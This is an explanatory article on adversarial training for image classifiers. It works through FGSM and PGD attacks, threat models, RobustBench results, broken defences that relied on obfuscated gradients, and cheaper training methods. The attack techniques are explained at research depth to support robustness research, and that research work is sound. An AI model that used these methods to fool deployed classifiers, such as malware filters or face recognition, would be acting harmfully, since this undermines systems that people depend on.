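# Adversarial training as a safety requirement for deployed neural networks: the methods and what they target

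## Why networks are trained on attacks before deployment

Adversarial training trains a neural network on inputs that an attack has altered to make it fail. A neural network is a function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. In ordinary training, an algorithm runs examples through the network, compares the outputs with the correct answers, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. In adversarial training, the algorithm also attacks the current network before each update by changing the examples to raise the loss. It then trains the network on the changed examples, keeping the original correct answers.

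Researchers developed adversarial training mainly on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, and later applied it to robots and language models. Papers commonly call it necessary before deploying a network where errors or attackers matter. Most of the premises behind that claim can be tested by measurement.

### Adversarial examples

Research on adversarial examples in deep networks began with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). The researchers took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a different label. For every network and every image they tried, they found a change that was hardly visible. After such changes, AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich". They called the altered images adversarial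 examples, meaning inputs that someone has changed on purpose so that a model gets them wrong.

A fair share of the altered images also fooled other networks, including ones trained on separate data. An attacker can therefore prepare an attack on a substitute model without seeing the real one. The networks tolerated random noise much better than adversarial changes. On handwritten digits, they still got about half of the answers right when random noise made the images barely legible, but adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

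Why should a tiny chosen change do more than a large random one? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an answer that needs only arithmetic. Take the simplest possible classifier, which multiplies each number in the image by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The images come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so 3,072 numbers in all. Suppose that every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and that the attacker may move each number up or down by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, about 3%. The attacker raises every value with a positive weight and lowers every value with a negative one. All 3,072 changes then push the score the same way:

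3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

No pixel changes visibly, and no single value moves the score by more than about 0.0003. If the attacker picked the directions at random, most of the contributions would cancel and the typical shift would be about 0.017, some 55 times smaller than the attack's 0.96. In general, the attack shifts the score by ε·m·n, where ε is the largest change to any one value, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values, so the shift grows with n even when ε stays the same. Whether a shift of 0.96 flips the decision depends on the initial gap between the scores, and it is nearly enough when that gap is about 1.

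A real network has no single weight per pixel. Its gradient can play the same part, since it gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. Goodfellow and his co-authors turned this into an attack called the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves up or down by the full ε. The attack takes little compute because it needs only one gradient calculation.

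Linearity is probably too simple an explanation for why the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) fools networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones, which contradicts the assumption that they are nearly linear there. FGSM still works, and it takes so little compute that it made training on attacks practical.

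### What the attacker may do

Calling a network "robust" means little without specifying the attacker. A threat model does this by stating what the attacker wants, knows and may change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could contradict the claim that the defence works.

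An attacker may want to cause any error or one particular error. A malware author, for example, wants the filter to accept a malicious program and doesn't care about making it block a harmless one. Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and full details of the defence, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and observe outputs. Research on defences usually assumes a white-box attacker, following an old rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a replaceable key is public.

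The attacker may change an image only within a limit, ε. For images, this is usually an ℓ∞ limit, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the list of changes to all the pixel values. The attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than ε. An ℓ2 limit caps the overall length of the change instead, and an ℓ0 limit caps the number of pixels that change. The usual ℓ∞ value of ε is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and often 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Researchers choose these values so that the correct label stays the same everywhere within the limit, and they don't need a person to relabel each altered image.

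### The training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the goal of adversarial training in one line, which most later work takes as its starting point:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

L(θ, x + δ, y) is the loss on the altered image, scored against the correct label. For each image separately, the "max" selects the allowed change δ that raises this loss most. This search, the inner maximisation, is an attack on the network. E is the average over images and labels from the data the network is meant to handle. The "min" selects the weights θ that make this average worst-case loss as small as possible. Without the "max", and with δ set to zero, the formula describes ordinary training.

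This form is attractive because it covers every allowed change to an image. If the inner maximum for an image is small enough, no allowed change fools the network on that image, even if the attacker uses a method nobody has invented yet. Earlier defences mostly targeted particular known attacks.

In practice, each training step searches for a damaging δ for every image in a small batch, then holds those changes fixed and updates the weights as if the altered images were ordinary data. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a version of this on handwritten digits, using FGSM as the search and giving clean and attacked images equal weight. The share of FGSM examples that the network got wrong fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they instead trained the same kind of network on images with random noise of the same maximum size, the error stayed between 86% and 91%, which suggests that the benefit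 came from searching for damaging changes and not merely from training on changed images.

### The argument for deployment

The case for adversarial training is that deployed networks may meet inputs chosen to defeat them, and ordinary training leaves them with no resistance to such inputs. Unlike most other remedies, adversarial training has not collapsed under serious attack. Networks should therefore go through it before deployment wherever failure on such inputs would matter.

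How likely an attacker is to choose a network's inputs depends heavily on the application. Mądry and colleagues name vision for autonomous cars, face recognition and malware detection, and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also lists medical diagnosis and surveillance. Spam and malware filters face paid opponents every day. The case for expecting attacks on road signs is much weaker, and Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars. They also give a reason to use attacks that doesn't depend on a real attacker. Suppose a system fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, whereas a deliberate search for the worst case might find it. On this view, attacks are a way to test a system, and withstanding a determined attack is evidence that it will also withstand unlucky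 random inputs.

The evidence for the claim about ordinary training is stronger. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that compares defences under identical conditions. For each model, it reports clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, the share that it still classifies correctly when an attack may alter them. The attack is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. Three follow gradients in different ways, and the fourth uses random search instead. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the ordinarily trained model on the leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%. The model that Mądry's group trained adversarially has 87.14% and 44.04%. The top model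 in April 2026, also adversarially trained, has 93.68% and 73.71%, but it is far larger and learned from 300 million extra synthetic images.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences without formal proofs that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they made the gradient missing, random or useless to an attack, although adversarial examples still existed. This is a form of gradient masking, in which a network appears robust because its gradients mislead the attack. Using attacks adapted to each defence, the researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The two defences that held were both forms of adversarial training. Mądry's version kept 47% accuracy in their tests at ε = 0.031, approximately the 8/255 budget.

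Thermometer encoding, one of the broken defences, shows how misleading a weak attack can be. It replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, so that small changes in brightness no longer pass smoothly into the network. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training and measured 80% robust accuracy, but the adapted attack reduced this to 30%, well below the accuracy of adversarial training alone. The inventors had trained the network only against an attack that the encoding itself had weakened.

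Published defences continued to fail under stronger attacks after 2018. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack and tested it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than published for nearly all of them, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13. Croce and Hein counted adversarial training among the few approaches that nobody had yet defeated. Talluri's (2026) review of the evaluation literature in *AUTO-ART* still describes defences whose claims fail under stronger attacks or wider threat models.

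These results make adversarial training the best-supported empirical defence against perturbations within a stated ε, but they don't show that it is necessary. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) recommends it when security against adversarial examples is a concern, because no other defence known at the time provided more security. The results give designers no reason to use it when such security is not a concern.

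### Do real attackers keep changes small?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) questioned the assumption that attackers must keep their changes imperceptible. They looked for a real system where this holds and found no convincing example. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. Malware authors can write any program that does the intended damage, rather than slightly altering a random file. A person on a face-recognition blacklist can wear any disguise that looks natural to the guards. An attacker may also change nothing and submit ordinary inputs until the model makes a mistake. Many defences make this last attack easier because they lower accuracy on unaltered inputs.

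They supported this with a small experiment on Mądry's digit classifier, the strongest defence of its kind at the time. The first attack drew a straight line across the image at a random angle, which left the digit perfectly readable but caused an error after a median of six attempts. The second changed only background pixels and succeeded on every image. Both attacks deliberately exceeded the ε that the network had trained for.

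Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, dissented, arguing that the right balance between clean and robust accuracy depends on the conditions a system will face, and that it is usually as unrealistic to assume that no attacker is ever present as to assume that one always is. RobustBench figures allow a rough estimate of where that balance lies. If all errors count equally and attackers stay within 8/255, Mądry's model makes fewer errors than the ordinary one once attacks account for about 15% of inputs. For the leading model of April 2026, the threshold is about 1.5%. The comparison is imperfect because the networks differ in size and training data, but it suggests that the loss of clean accuracy matters much less than it did in 2018.

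Training a network to resist small changes to its input does not help when someone covers a stop sign with a bag. The usual reply is that resisting small changes is a minimum test. Carlini and colleagues accept that a network can pass this test and still fail against realistic attacks. But they argue that a network that fails it will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too, since a real attacker can make the same small changes and others besides. Croce and colleagues likewise call robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient. A small, exactly defined set of allowed changes also lets different research groups measure the same thing.

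The reply seems right as a defence of testing on small changes. It is a weaker defence of training on them, because a network can learn to pass a minimum test and gain nothing outside it. Gilmer and colleagues note that FGSM's inventors meant the small-change setting as a toy problem and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems, but they judge that the best solutions do not seem to. Talluri cites later work by Dai and colleagues, who tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Accuracy fell below random guessing when the attacker could choose the most damaging of these. Any claim that training helps beyond the threat model it used therefore needs its own evidence.

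### Training, testing and certification

Adversarial training changes a network's weights, while adversarial testing means attacking the finished model and counting the failures without changing the weights. Developers may then use those failures to improve the model. The two terms are easy to confuse, and the difference also matters for the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A developer can test a model that wasn't trained on attacks. Testing is still necessary after adversarial training, because the training procedure gives no assurance that it worked.

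When an attack fails on an image, a better attack might have succeeded, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. Formal certification gives a lower bound, the share of inputs for which there is a mathematical proof that no change within a given limit alters the network's answer. For one certified model on the RobustBench list, proofs cover 32.24% of the test images, and the model classifies 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two close figures. Its clean accuracy is 44.73%, less than half that of the ordinary model, though some of the shortfall must come from its small size, since it has only five layers.

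The two kinds of claim also fail differently, as Jung and Szyller (2026) point out in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*. A single counterexample refutes a certificate but not a robust accuracy of 73%, which already allows for failure on about a quarter of inputs. Because that figure is an average, it can hide inputs that are far easier to attack than the rest. To find some, Jung and Szyller planted "canaries" in the training data, which were images near a class boundary that they had mislabelled. After adversarial training, they tried to push the network's answer on these images back to the original label. They succeeded on 91.10% of the canaries that the network had learned, while a conventional attack on ordinary images succeeded on 36.82%. The gap illustrates that the standard test would have missed the canaries, but it does not measure the risk to normal inputs,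 because the canaries were mislabelled and chosen to be weak.

### Approximating the worst case

The guarantee in the training objective depends on finding the true inner maximum, which nobody can do for a network of useful size. The loss has many separate peaks as the image varies, and climbing one does not reveal whether another is higher. Computing robust accuracy exactly under these limits is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method for doing it stays feasible as the problem grows.

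So every training method uses the highest-loss input change its search finds, and the loss at that change can be lower than the true maximum but never higher. Training reduces the loss that the search finds. It can do this by making the network resistant or by making the search fail, and the two look alike during training.

Kurakin and colleagues found that training an ImageNet network on a one-step attack gave it little protection against an attack with many steps. When attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 255, the network classified 74.5% of images correctly under the one-step attack. Its accuracy fell to 3.0% under an attack that took many small steps towards the class the network rated least likely. A network with no adversarial training scored 1.8% under that second attack.

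Three families of methods address this. The most direct lengthens the search by taking several small gradient steps instead of one large one, as projected gradient descent (PGD) does, though each step requires another pass through the network. The second keeps the search short but varies it, for example by starting from a random point within the limit, so that the network cannot adapt to one predictable attack. The third adds terms or extra steps to training that smooth the loss surface around each image or around the network's weights. A short search is more likely to end near the true maximum when the surface has no sharp local peaks.

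*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) replaces the search for adversarial inputs with a penalty calculated from which of the network's units are active for a given input. This takes about as much compute as 2.8 steps of PGD. For perturbations limited in ℓ2 norm, the resulting digit classifiers match 40-step PGD training up to a perturbation size of 0.012 relative to the input, and three-step PGD training up to 0.02. They fall behind at larger sizes because the penalty describes the network only very close to each image.

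## More attack steps: PGD training of an image classifier

To address the weakness of one-step attacks, Mądry and colleagues used a longer search, projected gradient descent (PGD), which recomputes the gradient before each small step. PGD training dates from 2017 and is still a common starting point for new methods. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests a new network component on classifiers trained against ten-step PGD.

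### The attack and the training loop

PGD starts from a random point within the limit around the image x and repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the altered image after t steps, and α is the step size, which is smaller than ε. The attack increases the loss, but it is called "descent" because this is equivalent to decreasing the negative of the loss. Π is projection, which moves the altered image back to the nearest allowed one. Under an ℓ∞ limit, projection handles each pixel value separately. If a value starts at 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 and ε = 8, it can end anywhere from 92 to 108. With α = 2, an upward step from 107 would give 109, so projection sets the value to 108.

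Training with K attack steps repeats the following loop:

1. Take a small batch of images with their correct labels.
2. Add a random change between −ε and ε to every pixel value.
3. Hold the weights fixed and apply the PGD update K times.
4. Hold the altered images fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss on them, using the original labels.

Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from only one random start per image in each batch. Each image is used many times during training, and the attack starts from a new random point each time.

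### A worked example

Suppose the attacker controls a single number d, which may lie between −8 and 8, and that a change of d raises the loss by

d − d²/8

The slope of this curve is 1 − d/4. At d = 0 the slope is 1, so FGSM takes its full step to d = 8. The net gain in loss there is 8 − 64/8 = 0, because the step overshot the peak and the loss fell back to its starting value. PGD with steps of 2 moves first to d = 2, where the gain is 1.5, and then to d = 4, where it is 2. The slope at d = 4 is zero, so the attack stops there, at the highest point in the allowed range.

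From a random start, PGD usually ends near the peak but not exactly on it. For example, from d = 1 it moves to 3, then to 5, then back to 3, and the gain is 1.875 at both 3 and 5. Even from the far end, d = −8, it reaches the peak in six steps of 2.

The difference matters more in training than in a single attack. FGSM training tests the loss only at d = 8, where it is no higher than on the unaltered input, so it misses the increase of 2 at a change of 4. Weights that produce this loss curve therefore achieve as low a loss in FGSM training as weights that keep the loss flat.

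### Why training may hold the attack fixed

The last step of the loop treats the altered images as ordinary data, even though a change in the weights also changes which alteration is the worst. Mądry and colleagues justified this with Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation. Under the theorem, if one allowed alteration gives a higher loss than all the others, the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the ordinary gradient at that alteration. Roughly, the loss is flat around its peak, so a small shift in the peak's position barely affects its height.

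Suppose the example also has a weight w, so that the loss is w·d − d²/8. The loss peaks at d = 4w, where it equals 2w², so at w = 1 the peak height changes at a rate of 4 per unit of w. Holding d at 4 and varying only w also gives a rate of 4. If training lowers w to 0.9, the true peak falls from 2 to 1.62, and the loss at the old attack point falls to 1.6. Other points give the wrong rate, such as 0 at the unaltered input and 8 at the point that FGSM chose.

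Real networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions. Many contain units that output zero for any negative input, so the loss has kinks where its gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues argue that training practically never lands exactly on a kink. A more serious problem is that PGD finds a local peak in the loss, which may not be the highest. Mądry and colleagues respond by applying the theorem only to a region where that local peak is the highest point. The weight update then lowers the worst loss in that region, but a higher peak elsewhere can remain or grow.

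Ties between maxima can also make a training step raise the worst-case loss. The paper's appendix states that following the gradient at any one of several tied maxima lowers this loss, which is false in general. Suppose two allowed changes to an image give losses of w and −w, which tie at w = 0. Following the gradient of the first loss lowers w, but this raises the second loss and therefore the worst case. Exact ties must be rare, but near-ties have much the same effect when the weight update is not tiny, and the group's own experiments suggest that near-ties are common. The better argument for the procedure is that the loss on PGD examples fell steadily throughout training.

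### Does PGD find the worst case?

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images to see how much the starting point mattered. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The loss peaks it reached were about as far apart as random points within the perturbation limit. Each image therefore had many distinct adversarial examples, nearly all about equally damaging.

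The researchers inferred that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better than PGD, and conjectured that a network trained to resist PGD would resist all such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated maxima with higher loss might exist. More restarts can't rule out gradient masking, because misleading gradients can cause PGD to get stuck from every starting point, making the losses cluster at too low a value.

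Attacks of a different kind provide a better check on the conjecture. The group's CIFAR-10 classifier kept 45.8% accuracy under its hardest test, a 20-step PGD attack. AutoAttack, which includes a random search that needs no gradients, reduced the accuracy of the copy on the RobustBench leaderboard only to 44.04%. A loss of less than two points is small by this field's standards, so the conjecture has held up well for this network.

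### What the longer search achieved on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 experiments used ε = 8 and seven steps of size 2, on the scale from 0 to 255. Seven such steps can cover 14 units, most of the 16-unit range open to each pixel value. Mądry and colleagues trained a standard image network and a version with layers ten times as wide. They trained each in three ways, with these results:

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | 7-step PGD | 20-step PGD |
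|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary training | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard, FGSM training | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard, PGD training | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide, ordinary training | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM training | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD training | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

PGD training gave the wide network substantial resistance to an attack with almost three times as many steps as the one it trained on. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 45.8%, so seven steps miss some damaging changes, but the loss is gradual. Attackers without access to the network did worse: accuracy was 64.2% on adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% on examples made on an ordinarily trained one.

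The wide network lost 7.9 points of clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or similar architecture and still finds a substantial drop, so differences in network design do not explain it.

At this ε, both FGSM-trained networks scored zero against PGD, lower than the ordinary networks. They also classified FGSM images more accurately than unaltered ones, which should not happen if the attack makes images harder to classify.

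Kurakin and colleagues had already seen this on ImageNet and named it label leaking. Their FGSM-trained network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly but 88.7% of images that FGSM had altered with ε = 8. FGSM uses the correct label to choose its direction, and a single step alters the image so predictably that the network can learn to infer the label from the alteration. The effect disappeared when they used a one-step attack towards the class the network rated least likely, which doesn't require the correct label. Accuracy on attacked images was then 73.4%, below the clean accuracy of 77.3%.

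Training on this least-likely-class attack removed the leak, but the ImageNet network trained this way resisted one-step attacks but not multi-step ones. Mądry and colleagues found that at smaller values of ε, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD reach similar points, in which case FGSM is a reasonable attack to train on. At larger values, one-step training can collapse abruptly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting.

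### Small networks cannot learn the task

Kurakin and colleagues also trained on multi-step attacks but saw no benefit. They suspected that their networks were too small, and the later experiments support this.

Mądry's group trained a series of digit classifiers, starting with one that had only two filters in its first layer and doubling the size each time. The small networks could learn to recognise digits under ordinary training, but under PGD training they gave the same answer for every image. A robust classifier has to keep its boundary outside a box around each training image, rather than just between the images, and this takes a more complicated boundary than a small network can form. Some capacity beyond the minimum also helps, but on CIFAR-10 the wide network gained more in clean accuracy (7.9 points) than in accuracy under 20-step PGD (2.1 points).

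On digits, the full-sized network did far better than any CIFAR-10 model. Trained against 40-step PGD with ε = 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, it kept 89.3% accuracy under 100-step attacks with 20 restarts. It used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of these compared single pixel values with a threshold. If a pixel is far enough below the threshold, no change within ε affects the filter's output. This works well for digits because most of their pixels are close to black or white, whereas colour photographs have no such gap between light and dark pixels. That probably explains much of the difference between the two datasets, and perhaps also why the digit network's accuracy fell sharply once attacks went slightly beyond ε = 0.3. When the researchers built the same features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled it on every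 test image, so the adversarially trained network must have learned more than these thresholds.

### Reducing the cost

Each attack step needs a forward and backward pass through the network to compute the gradient, and updating the weights needs one more. Seven-step PGD training therefore takes about eight such passes per update, while ordinary training takes one. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2019) reports that ordinary CIFAR-10 training took 780 minutes and seven-step PGD training took 5,418, almost seven times as long.

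Training with fewer PGD steps is faster but makes the network less robust. In *You Only Propagate Once*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained the same wide network with three, five and ten steps. Accuracy under 20-step PGD was 39.18%, 43.85% and 47.04% respectively, while clean accuracy fell from 90.07% with three steps to 87.30% with ten. This is the most direct evidence that the number of steps matters, since it was the main difference between the runs.

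"Free" training, the method of Shafahi and colleagues, avoids extra passes by computing the gradients for both the weights and the image in the same backward pass. The gradient for the image takes almost no additional computation. The method then updates both at once, changing the weights to lower the loss and the image to raise it. Because one pass yields only one attack step, the method trains on the same batch m times in a row, building on the same alteration each time. It also divides the number of epochs by m, which keeps the total work about the same as in ordinary training. Each new batch starts with the alteration left over from the previous one.

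With m = 8, free training took 785 minutes and reached 46.82% accuracy under 20-step PGD, against 45.84% for seven-step PGD training. It also made adversarial training on ImageNet practical for small laboratories. Shafahi and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on four graphics processors in about two days, whereas an earlier project had used 128. At ε = 4/255, free training kept 31.8% accuracy, compared with 36.3% for two-step PGD training, which runs a separate search for adversarial examples and took about three and a half times as long.

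Zhang and colleagues' method, YOPO, uses the fact that a change to the image affects the rest of the network only through the first layer. By the chain rule, the gradient for the image is the product of how the loss depends on the first layer's output and how that output depends on the image. Computing the first factor requires a pass through the whole network, but the second involves only one layer. YOPO computes the first factor once and holds it fixed for n attack steps, recalculating only the second. It repeats this m times, adds up the weight gradients from the m full passes, and then updates the weights. YOPO-5-3, with m = 5 and n = 3, takes fifteen attack steps with five full passes. Free training is close to the case n = 1, but it updates the weights after every pass.

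Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on the same wide network:

| Training | Time (minutes) | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 233 | 95.03% | 0.00% |
| 10-step PGD | 2,713 | 87.30% | 47.04% |
| Free, m = 8 | 667 | 86.29% | 47.00% |
| YOPO-5-3 | 476 | 86.70% | 47.98% |

YOPO-5-3 was 5.7 times as fast as PGD training, but the shorter training schedule contributed more to this than the faster search did. YOPO-5-3 needs five full passes per update, while ten-step PGD needs eleven, a factor of 2.2. The researchers also trained YOPO for 40 epochs and PGD for 105, a factor of 2.6. Multiplying the two factors gives 5.8, almost exactly the measured speed-up. The researchers justify the shorter schedule on the grounds that YOPO converges in fewer epochs because it uses every full pass to improve the weights.

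Under AutoAttack, RobustBench lists robust accuracy of 44.83% for YOPO, 44.04% for PGD training and 41.47% for free training. YOPO's approximation therefore does not appear to reduce robustness, while free training's near-equality under 20-step PGD was partly due to the weaker test. Shafahi and colleagues found that batch size and network width also affect robustness, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

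### More data and larger networks

PGD training's 44.04% is now near the bottom of the leaderboard, and the search for adversarial examples has changed little since. Part of the improvement comes from better training objectives, including TRADES, which adds a term that smooths the loss around each input. The best network with the same architecture as Mądry's reaches 58.04% when trained without extra images.

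Larger networks alone added little beyond this. On RobustBench, one research group's two networks trained without extra images have robust accuracies of 56.82% for the smaller and 57.14% for the larger. The larger design reached 65.87% when the group trained it with additional images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and networks can become much more robust on those than on new ones, a problem known as robust overfitting.

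Most of the later records come from training on synthetic images. A generative model trained on CIFAR-10 can produce as many new pictures of the ten classes as researchers want. The quality of these images matters as well as their number. Networks of the same large design reached 66.10% in 2021 with 100 million synthetic images and 70.69% in 2023 with 50 million from a better generator, although other training details also changed.

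Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, set the current record of 73.71%. They trained a network with 366 million weights on 500 million synthetic samples, drawn from 300 million different images, and mixed in real CIFAR-10 images. They still attacked each image with ten PGD steps, so each update took about nine times as much compute as in ordinary training.

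To choose these sizes, they first trained a range of smaller networks and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the resources used:

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The loss L combines performance on clean and attacked images. B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones, measured by FID, a standard score where zero is perfect. At an FID of zero, B is 9.89 and E is 0.48. For the researchers' best generator, with an FID of 1.65, the fitted formulas give a B of about 7.5 and an E of about 0.56.

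Putting the record network's values into the formula gives a loss L of 0.06 + 0.075 + 0.56, or about 0.695. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a line that converts loss into accuracy under PGD: accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L. It predicts about 74%, very close to the actual result. The formula also indicated that the previous record network was too large for the amount of data it had seen. With the same compute, a network less than a third of that size, trained on more images, reached 71.59%, almost a point higher.

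### A ceiling near 90%

The first two terms of the formula shrink as the network and dataset grow, but E does not. In the record run, E accounts for about four fifths of the predicted loss. Halving the other two terms would require a network 18 times as large and 20 times as many images, or more than 350 times the compute, and would add only about five points of accuracy. With unlimited resources, predicted accuracy levels off near 84% with today's best synthetic images and near 90% with perfect ones. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, several hundred million times the compute of the record run.

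These figures extrapolate far beyond the experiments, which used networks of up to 316 million weights and mostly up to 100 million images. A second formula, fitted by the researchers to the same kind of data, gives an E of 0.52 for perfect images, which would make the ceiling about 87%. The prediction also assumes that training methods and architectures stay much as they are. The evidence for the slow return on additional compute is stronger than the evidence for the exact ceiling.

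The ceiling may exist because the attack changes some images so much that people misclassify them too. The researchers showed three members of their team the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had defeated the record network, and the three got many of them wrong. If they would have classified all the remaining test images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The attack had made some objects unrecognisable and turned others into convincing pictures of something else, such as a horse that now looked like a dog. Using the human answers and those of GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, the researchers judged 727 images invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted. Excluding these images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

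Three colleagues are a very small sample, and the match between 90.46% and the fitted ceiling may be partly luck. But the invalid images undermine the assumption that ε = 8/255 is small enough to leave the correct label unchanged. That assumption seems to fail for about 7% of the test set when the attack targets a highly robust network. It can also fail during training. The researchers show an image of a horse that ten-step PGD turned into something between a horse and a dog. Training still treats "horse" as the correct label for such images, so it penalises the network for a reasonable response.

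### The record since 2024

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the 73.71% network as first on RobustBench. The second-place entry modifies the same network after training. It scored 75.28% under standard AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the modification lowered its score to 73.10%, below the original network's 73.71%.

In September, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reported 76.63% robust accuracy at the same ε without any adversarial training. The network consists of coupled oscillators, units that repeatedly adjust to their neighbours, and starts each run from random states. Before learning the labels, it learns to predict one altered view of an image from another. Because its answers vary between runs, the researchers used a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 random draws, and they caution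 that the score is not directly comparable with those on the leaderboard. Robustness fell sharply when they changed the oscillators from two dimensions to four, although clean accuracy rose. The result seriously challenges the view that high robust accuracy requires training on attacks, though it doesn't replace the record.

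## Randomised attacks: single-step training and its sudden collapse

Free training and YOPO reduce the computation PGD training needs by sharing passes through the network. A simpler method returns to a single FGSM step but starts it from a random point near the image. Each update then takes two passes, compared with eight for seven-step PGD. At the usual ε of 8/255, this method gives most of the robustness of PGD training, but it can fail abruptly during training, and researchers still disagree about why.

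### A random step before the gradient

The random start was first used in an attack. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) investigated why ImageNet networks trained on one-step attacks looked more robust than they were. They measured the cosine of the angle between the directions in which a one-step attack and a multi-step attack changed the same image. The cosine is 1 when the directions agree and 0 when they are perpendicular. It averaged 0.13 on an ordinary network and 0.02 on the same architecture after one-step adversarial training. This training had curved the loss surface near each image, so the gradient there no longer pointed towards damaging changes.

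Their attack, R+FGSM, first takes a random step to get out of the bent region, and only then computes a gradient:

x′ = x + α · sign(z)

x″ = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(θ, x′, y))

Here z is a list of random numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The researchers used α = ε/2, so the random step and the gradient step can each change a pixel value by at most ε/2, and the two together by at most ε.

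They tested a version of the attack that targets the class the network rates least likely, with ε = 16/256. The adversarially trained network misclassified 26.6% of images under the plain one-step attack and 64.8% when a random step came first. Two gradient steps without a random step raised the error rate to only 58.3%, so on this network a random first step was more effective than a gradient first step.

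Training on the new attack was much less successful. A digit classifier trained on R+FGSM reached more than 90% accuracy under R+FGSM, but only 18.0% under 20-step PGD. Luck probably played a large part in that figure. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) repeated the training with ten random seeds and reported an average robust accuracy of 34.58%, with a standard deviation of 36 points.

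### A uniform start and one full step

Wong and colleagues traced the weakness to the limited set of changes that R+FGSM can produce. Each pixel value moves by ε/2 at random and then by ε/2 with the gradient, so it ends at −ε, 0 or ε and never in between. Their own method allows intermediate values:

1. Draw a starting change for every pixel value, uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient at the shifted image and move every value by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
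3. Clip each total change to the range from −ε to ε, which is the same projection that PGD uses.
4. Update the weights on the resulting image, using the original label.

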